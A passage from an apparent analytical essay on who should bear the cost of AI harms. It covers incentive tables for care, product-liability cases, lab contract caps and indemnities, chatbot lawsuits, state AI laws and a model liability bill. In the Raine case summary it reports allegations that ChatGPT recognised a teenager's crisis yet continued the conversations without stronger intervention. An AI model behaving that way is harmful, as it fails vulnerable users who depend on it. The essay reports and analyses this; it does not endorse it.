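Making either manufacturers or users fully responsible can leave the other side with no reason to be careful. For example, if a hypothetical accident causes a loss of 100, and taking care would cost the manufacturer 3 and the user 2, whichever side bears none of the loss may have no reason to pay for care.

| Who takes care | Chance of accident | Expected loss | Cost of care | Total cost |
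|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10% | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Maker only | 5% | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| User only | 6% | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Both | 2% | 2 | 5 | 7 |

If users bear every loss, a user will spend 2 to reduce the expected loss by 4. The maker gains nothing by taking care, so the total cost, including precautions, falls only from 10 to 8. If the maker has to compensate users fully regardless of what they did, it will spend 3 to reduce the expected loss by 5. Users then have no financial reason to be careful, so the total cost is again 8.

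Sharing every loss in fixed proportions can be worse. If the maker pays 55% and the user 45%, the maker would have to spend 3 to save 2.75, and the user would have to spend 2 to save 1.80, so neither takes care and the total is 10. No other fixed split would lead both to take care, because the maker would need to bear at least 75% of the loss and the user at least two thirds.

Makers and users both take care if what they pay depends on how they behaved. If the maker pays only when it has been careless, it will spend 3 on care to avoid an expected bill of 6 or more. Users then bear the remaining losses, so they will spend 2 on care to reduce their expected loss from 5 to 2. Strict liability gives the same result if careless users lose their right to compensation. In both cases, the total of spending on care and expected losses falls to 7.

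Juries come close to this when they divide a loss by fault, as they did in the meat grinder and post-hole digger cases. But the ruling against Robinson gave Reed-Prentice no legal reason to make a $200 change, even though the company knew exactly what its customer was doing.

### Whether liability prevents accidents

The example assumes that people respond to the threat of paying damages, and that courts can identify who was careless at no cost. US traffic deaths per mile driven fell after Larsen's case, but new federal safety standards for cars took effect the same year, so it's hard to tell how much liability contributed.

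Small aircraft provided a better test. By the mid-1980s manufacturers were blaming lawsuits for a collapse in sales, and in 1986 Cessna stopped making piston-engine planes. The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 ended manufacturers' liability for most accidents involving small planes more than 18 years old. Because passing that age had not affected liability before the Act, the economists Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok could examine how accidents changed when it did.

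*Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2012) estimated that ending the manufacturer's liability reduced a plane's chance of an accident by about 14%. Owners retired some older planes, pilots made fewer flights at night, and more of them wore seat belts and filed flight plans. Accidents that didn't involve mechanical failure, which pilots have more control over, fell noticeably. Pilots and owners evidently took more care when they or their families had less chance of compensation from the manufacturer. This is much like the risk compensation in the previous section, except that the protection was financial.

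The study gives good evidence that users respond to liability, but very little about how manufacturers respond. The planes affected were already at least 18 years old, so the Act couldn't make manufacturers design them less carefully, and manufacturers remained liable for the first 18 years of every new plane's life. The study therefore doesn't show that ending liability altogether would make flying safer. Congress also kept some protection for people with no control over the flight, since someone on the ground can still sue the manufacturer of an older plane.

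Broader studies have reached different conclusions. Paul Rubin and Joanna Shepherd (2007) compared US states that had limited lawsuits in various ways between 1981 and 2000, and estimated that the limits had prevented about 24,000 accidental deaths. They suggested that people took more precautions, and that lower prices let them buy more medicines and safety equipment. But one limit, which reduced awards to insured victims, was associated with more deaths. States often changed several rules at once, which makes it hard to separate the effects. Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black (2022) found that patient safety in hospitals generally worsened after five states capped damages for medical malpractice. Doctors and hospitals control most of the danger to patients, who can do little to make up for careless treatment.

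The legal scholars Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell used some of this evidence in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010). They argued that companies selling popular products already have good reasons to make them safe, because customers avoid dangerous products and regulators set standards. Studies of small aircraft, cars and a childhood vaccine had not found that liability clearly improved safety. Many victims also have insurance, and getting a dollar to a victim costs more than a dollar in legal expenses on average.

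Legal expenses can reverse the result of the earlier example. Under strict liability with two careful parties, the maker expects to pay 2 in compensation. If legal expenses add another 2, the total cost rises from 7 to 9, which is worse than the 8 when users bear their own losses.

John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky replied in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law* (2010) that this evidence fell far short of justifying an end to liability. A few studies that fail to detect a benefit don't prove there is none, especially when regulation and liability changed at the same time. They also objected to judging liability only by how well it prevents accidents and compensates victims. In their view, a lawsuit lets an injured person hold a company responsible for a wrong, which insurance doesn't do.

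Polinsky and Shavell make a good case that liability adds little when customers can recognize danger and regulators are effective. Their argument is much weaker when the victim is a bystander, as the defrauded tenant is. If the loss in the example falls on a bystander, neither the maker nor the user has a financial reason to take care without liability, so the total is 10. A liability system that lowers the total to 9 is then worth its legal expenses.

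### How far AI resembles these products

The best parallel with Larsen's case is that misuse of a popular chatbot is as predictable as a car crash. A lab can't prevent all misuse, but by the same reasoning it would have to take reasonable care to limit the damage. Showing that other labs take the same risks wouldn't be a sufficient defense. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Most tugboats lacked one, but the court still found the owner careless because a receiver was cheap compared with the cargo it could have saved.

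We can use the removed-guard cases to distinguish between kinds of fine-tuning that can look alike from outside. Someone who deliberately removes a model's safeguards is like the factory that cut a hole in the gate, while the property-software firm that weakens a model's refusals by training it on ordinary letters is more like the farmer whose shield broke in normal use. A lab that invites customers to fine-tune its model but never tests whether harmless training damages the safeguards has made much the same mistake as the company that never tested its shield against the ground.

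Warnings could help here, but a lab would have to do more than tell the software firm that fine-tuning carries risks. It would also have to tell the firm which tests to run after fine-tuning and how to repair the model if it fails them.

DeVries is less useful to the tenant. The model can write letters without a connection to a payment system, so a similar rule probably wouldn't require the lab to warn about that connection, however foreseeable it was. The agency chose to combine the two, so it would be in a better position to notice the danger.

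Product law usually judges a design as it was when it left the manufacturer. This makes sense for a molding machine like Reed-Prentice's, because the company couldn't watch what happened to it in every factory. It also makes some sense for an open-weight model. But a lab can monitor a hosted model, change it every week and withdraw it in an emergency, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. Judging the lab only by the model as it was at launch would ignore most of the care the lab could take.

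If courts expected more of labs that keep control of their models, developers could have a bad incentive to reduce their responsibilities by publishing the weights. A court could avoid this by treating easily removable safeguards as part of the original design, as the forklift case suggests. However, that would make open-weight models riskier to publish, even those with large benefits to defenders and researchers.

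Most of these cases also concern physical injuries to people whose employers or suppliers were careless. AI fraud involves a criminal who intends harm, as in the gun cases, and the tenant loses money but is not physically hurt. American courts often refuse to award damages for purely financial losses in product cases, so a rule that helped Liriano might not help the tenant recover the rent.

Finally, MacPherson knew who had made his car, but a fraud victim may not know which model wrote a letter, or whether a model wrote it. In the earlier example, a careless maker with careful users faces an expected bill of 6 and can avoid it by spending 3. If only one victim in five can identify the maker, the expected bill falls to 1.2, and taking care costs more than it saves. If a lab hosts the model, its records could help a court connect the letter to the model, but a fraudster who runs an open-weight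 model on a laptop may leave no such record.

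## Who pays for AI harm under contracts, court cases and new laws

A fraud victim who traces a letter to a lab's model still has to establish who must pay for the harm. Contracts between labs and their customers usually settle part of that question in advance. Courts and legislatures decide how far those contracts apply, especially to people like the tenant who never agreed to one.

### What customers agree to

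Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, businesses get the model "as is," so Anthropic doesn't promise that the model's answers are accurate or suit the customer's purpose. The customer has to decide whether an answer is good enough to use and whether a person should review it first. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which cover individuals, put the risk of using ChatGPT's answers on the user alone. Users also agree to take disputes to an arbitrator instead of a court, unless they opt out within 30 days of opening an account.

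Both companies cap what they owe their customers. They also require some customers to indemnify them, which means paying for claims that others bring against the lab. The table compares these terms with Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) and a May 2025 version of OpenAI's business agreement.

| Terms | Cap on what the lab owes | Claims against the lab that the customer must pay for |
|---|---|---|
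| Anthropic, business | 12 months' fees | Claims about inputs or breaches of the usage policy |
| OpenAI, business | 12 months' fees | Claims about the customer's content or applications, or breaches of the agreement |
| Anthropic, consumer | Six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | Claims arising from the user's access to or use of the service |
| OpenAI, consumer | 12 months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | Claims arising from use by a business, but none for individuals |

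Someone who pays $20 a month could recover at most $240 from OpenAI or $120 from Anthropic, however much they lost, unless local law overrides the cap. Loyal Agents, a project on the duties that AI agents should owe their users, found in April 2026 that Google also capped its liability, at the greater of $200 or 12 months' fees, and xAI at the greater of $100 or the fees paid. According to the contract-tracking site ConductAtlas, OpenAI kept its cap at 12 months' fees in its 2026 business terms.

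Users are also responsible for what AI agents do for them. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) apply this rule to "dots," the agents it began adding to ChatGPT in October, and tell users to set limits and review the agents' actions. Holding users responsible is reasonable when an agent makes a purchase they could have forbidden, but less reasonable when it doesn't follow a clear instruction, because users can't retrain it.

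Customers can bear the cost of a lab's safety measures. Anthropic's business terms let it suspend access when the law requires it or when it sees a risk to its services, and they rule out any liability for the customer's losses. Under those terms, a company that lost access to Fable 5 for nearly three weeks in June would have had to cover its own losses.

### The copyright exception

Labs do accept one large risk. Anthropic and OpenAI both promise to pay if somebody sues a business customer because the model's output infringed a copyright or other intellectual property right, and neither company's liability cap applies to this promise. According to a commentary on Mondaq, IBM and Google made similar promises before Anthropic did, and such promises generally exclude people who use free versions.

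OpenAI withdraws its protection if the customer knew the output was likely to infringe, or disabled or ignored the relevant filters. This resembles the rule in the previous section that led both sides to take care, because OpenAI has a reason to stop its models from copying protected work and customers have a reason to leave the filters on.

Neither company makes a comparable promise about fraud, injury or bad advice. They may cover copyright partly because large customers demanded that protection before they would buy. Labs also choose the training data, so it is hard for them to argue that copying is the customer's fault.

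### How the bill gets back to the deployer

Suppose the rental agency buys access directly from a lab for $6,000 a year, and the fraudster's letters cost 100 tenants $1,500 each, or $150,000 in total. If the agency compensates the tenants and then asks the lab to contribute, the lab owes at most $6,000, or 4% of the loss.

The tenants never accepted the cap, so it doesn't bind them and they could sue the lab for the full $150,000. But if they won, the lab could try to recover the money from the agency. Anthropic's indemnity covers claims related to users' inputs or to breaches of its usage policy, and a request for a scam letter is an input that breaches the policy. OpenAI's May 2025 wording covers any claim related to the customer's application, even if the customer followed every rule. The caps don't limit what the agency owes under either indemnity. Anthropic can't recover losses to the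 extent that they arise from its own lawbreaking or breach of contract, so it and the agency might spend years arguing about who was at fault for the fraud.

The indemnity protects the lab only up to the amount the agency can pay. If the agency has $50,000, the lab still bears $100,000 of the tenants' $150,000 loss. In Commey's terms, the lab's share of the harm (χ) is then two thirds, even though the contract appears to reduce it to zero. A court judgment against the lab would therefore preserve much of its incentive to prevent harm when its customers are small, but much less when they can pay the indemnity.

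In *Can we rely on information sharing?* (2023), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter AI rules, used such terms to argue against regulating only deployers. It was responding to a claim in the debate over the EU's AI Act that deployers with legal duties would demand safety assurances from their suppliers. The institute examined the terms of OpenAI, Meta, Google, Anthropic and Inflection AI, and found that all five supplied their services "as is" and excluded most kinds of damages. It argued that small companies would lack the bargaining power to change these terms.

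In 2023, Anthropic required businesses to cover essentially any claim related to their access, even if they had broken no rules. Its current business terms are narrower and include the copyright promise, perhaps because Anthropic competes for large customers. Individuals, who can't negotiate, still have to accept a very broad indemnity.

The labs' best argument for these terms is that deployers control how people use the model. A lab may sell the same model at the same price to a poetry website and a hospital. If it had to pay for every loss at the hospital, it would probably charge the poetry website more too. Anthropic says in its consumer terms that it wouldn't offer the service without the limits. The argument is strong when harm occurs because the agency didn't phone a landlord, but weak when the cause is a flaw in the model that only the lab could have found.

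In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, who was booking flights after a grandmother's death, that customers could claim a bereavement discount up to 90 days after buying a ticket. The airline's policy didn't allow refunds after travel. In Moffatt v. Air Canada (2024), a British Columbia tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. Air Canada knew its own policy and could have checked the chatbot's answers against it, so making the airline pay gave an incentive to the company that could prevent similar mistakes.

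### Is a chatbot a product?

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the chatbot service Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son Sewell Setzer died by suicide in February 2024. The company argued that the chatbot's words were protected speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case continue. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as its lack of age checks, and declined to rule at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech.

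The judge also allowed a claim against Google as a component maker, because Garcia alleged that Google helped integrate its models into the app. The ruling matters to labs because they often supply the model inside another company's product. But Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury or appeals court decided either question.

In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI for wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). They alleged that ChatGPT had recognized how serious the conversations were but never ended them, according to Fortune (2025). They also alleged that OpenAI blocked requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use the same technology for conversations about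 self-harm. If so, OpenAI was more careful where it had promised to pay, although it is probably easier to recognize a request for song lyrics than to decide when to cut off someone in distress.

OpenAI blamed Raine's death at least partly on his "misuse" of ChatGPT, TechSpot reported. It argued that he had broken its rules against seeking advice about suicide, and pointed to the clause that tells users not to rely on ChatGPT's answers as their only source of truth. MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) reports that OpenAI also said ChatGPT had directed him to crisis services or trusted people more than 100 times. OpenAI (2025) added in a public statement that the family's complaint quoted his chats selectively.

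The 100 referrals are relevant evidence of care, though the family could argue that a system that detected the danger so often should have done more. The contract terms are a much weaker defense, because OpenAI could foresee that a teenager in crisis might ignore them. Adam's father, Matthew Raine, told the US Senate that he objected more generally to companies that "hide behind fine print to conceal evidence of harm to children" (Raine, 2025, *Questions for the Record*).

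In February 2026 a San Francisco judge agreed to coordinate 12 lawsuits against OpenAI and paused them until a trial judge was assigned, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). Raine's case is one of them. Bernard and Hendrix reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) that four more people sued in October and that their lawyers expected those cases to join the group.

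### When the victim never used the chatbot

The tenant's position is closer to that of people hurt by someone else's use of ChatGPT. A woman whose husband died in a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025 alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss the case, arguing that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that she is also contesting a free-speech defense.

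In another case, brought by a stalking victim, OpenAI may find it harder to argue that it couldn't foresee the harm. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* reports her allegations that she told OpenAI about the user and that the company called her report "extremely serious and troubling" but did nothing further. If courts hold labs responsible for dangers they know about, labs will have a strong reason to act on such reports, but they might also have a reason to monitor less so that they know less. Courts can avoid this by asking what a careful lab would have discovered.

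State governments have made different claims. On October 14, 2026, eight attorneys general sued OpenAI, mainly alleging that it falsely claimed its products were safe. Florida had sued in June over similar concerns. Bernard and Hendrix report that the eight complaints also mention the Hugging Face break-in, and that Iowa added a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. Penalties for exaggerated safety claims could reduce risk compensation, since parents and deployers who hear fewer reassurances have less reason to relax their own precautions.

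California's lawsuit of November 16 alleges that the break-in was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the *Los Angeles Times* report *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). OpenAI was running its own test on its own models, so it can't blame a deployer or a user who broke its terms. If California wins, the cost should stay with the company that could have prevented the harm.

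These lawsuits have probably changed some products. OpenAI published a list of planned safety improvements on the day the Raines sued and introduced parental controls about a month later. Character Technologies stopped open-ended chats for under-18s in November 2025. Regulators and journalists were also pressing both companies, so the changes can't be attributed to the lawsuits alone. A *Washington Post* columnist reported getting around OpenAI's parental controls within minutes, so visible changes made after a lawsuit don't always prevent much harm.

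### Duties to publish and duties to compensate

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that use more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model. Those with over $500 million in annual revenue must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days and must not punish employees who raise concerns. The state can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation, including breaking its own published plan.

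New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, imposes similar duties on large developers but gives them only 72 hours to report an incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, is the first state law to require large developers to undergo annual independent audits, beginning in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

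These are duties to publish, report and accept inspection. A fine goes to the government, so the tenant gets nothing from it. SB 53 also defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident, which excludes even a large rent fraud.

The laws could still reduce harm by exposing a lab that neglects its safeguards. The largest fine for a single violation is only 0.2% of $500 million, so the threat of embarrassment or a lawsuit may matter more. Kierans and colleagues argue that American negligence law can give even voluntary standards some legal force. By the same reasoning, a victim's lawyer could use a lab's published plan as evidence that the lab skipped a precaution it considered reasonable. That risk also gives labs a reason to promise as little as the law allows.

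In August, The Next Web reported that the White House's voluntary reviews examined some closed models for cyber risk but apparently did not cover open-source ones. CAISI has tested some open-weight models, but if the White House reviews delay only closed models, open-weight models will lag less far behind them, and hackers blocked from closed models will have better substitutes.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive creates a duty to compensate people harmed by defective products, and it counts software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products put on the market after December 9, 2026. Manufacturers and makers of defective components can be liable, and so can anyone who substantially modifies a product or sells it under their own name. A deployer that does none of these things usually isn't liable under the directive.

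Companies can't use contract terms to escape this liability, so the caps in the labs' terms wouldn't reduce an injured person's claim. A manufacturer also can't reduce what it owes because a third party, such as a hacker who exploited a security flaw, contributed to the damage. If the manufacturer still controls the product, it can be liable for defects that appear after a later update. This rule is relevant to hosted models because labs change them frequently.

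The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to private property and loss of private data. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, so the tenant still couldn't use it to recover the rent. Kierans and colleagues note that the EU abandoned a separate AI Liability Directive in early 2025. That proposal would have made some fault-based claims easier to prove, and in some countries those claims can include financial losses.

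Free and open-source software is exempt if its developer supplies it outside a commercial activity. A company that builds the software into a commercial product is liable for that product, and may have nobody to share the cost with. Lawyers could dispute whether the exemption covers a company such as Z.ai, which gives away its models' weights but also sells access to them.

### The reformers' bill

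In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute published a model bill for American states. *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (Tsalidis) would classify frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers. If a defective model causes harm, the lab, distributors and deployers whose conduct helped to cause it would be jointly liable, so a victim could collect the full amount from any of them. Those companies could then divide the damages according to how much each contributed to the harm.

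The bill would also void any contract that makes a deployer indemnify the lab. In the earlier example, suppose a court finds the model defective and holds the lab 20% responsible and the agency 80%. The lab's share is $30,000 and the agency's is $120,000. But if the agency has only $50,000, the lab has to pay the other $100,000. Labs can fairly object that this makes them pay for their customers' carelessness. Otherwise, though, the tenants, who could do even less about that carelessness, would be left $70,000 short.

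Courts applying the bill would consider how well the safeguards resist jailbreaks and fine-tuning, how thoroughly the lab tested the model, and whether it warned deployers about known risks. Labs would have to keep records for six years, and a court could assume that any missing records were unfavorable to the lab. Following regulations or common industry practice wouldn't by itself protect a lab from liability. These provisions could reduce harm as well as shift its costs, because a lab can avoid liability by taking adequate precautions.

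A developer could escape liability by proving that someone else's unforeseeable change to the model caused the harm. Routine fine-tuning wouldn't count, so a lab would remain responsible if fine-tuning on ordinary rent letters weakened its model's refusals. A change also wouldn't count if the developer should have known that releasing the model would make it possible. The developer of an open-weight model therefore couldn't simply blame whoever removed the safeguards, which reduces the incentive to publish weights to avoid liability.

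But an American court may struggle to collect from a developer in China. If the rental agency used a defective Chinese model, it might have to pay the full $150,000, so the bill would give deployers a reason to choose developers that can pay their share. The bill wouldn't stop a fraudster from running the same model on a laptop. The tenants in the example might not benefit either, because a court could decide that writing a polite, legitimate-looking letter doesn't make a model defective.

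### Deployers without insurance

Ordinary liability insurance may not cover AI mistakes, though many businesses assume it will. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for harm arising from generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley had already drafted a broader exclusion for policies that cover company directors and professional errors. Insurers have little data for pricing these risks, and a flaw in one popular model could produce claims from thousands of customers at once.

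A deployer can therefore owe money under its lab's indemnity without insurance to cover it. Some insurers now sell separate AI policies, but a small agency may not know it needs one until it faces a claim.

Losing insurance might make a deployer more careful, but only if it has enough money to lose. Suppose phoning landlords costs the agency $1,000 a year and prevents a 1% annual chance of the $150,000 fraud. The calls save $1,500 a year on average, so an agency that would have to pay the whole loss should make them. An agency with only $50,000 would go bankrupt before paying the rest, so the calls would save it only $500 a year. It has a financial reason to skip them even if the law makes it fully liable.

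An insurer could correct this by covering the full loss and charging $1,500 less to agencies that record their calls. The small agency would have little reason to buy this policy, since much of the premium would protect the tenants' money rather than its own. A legislature could require the insurance, or the lab could make it a condition of using the model.
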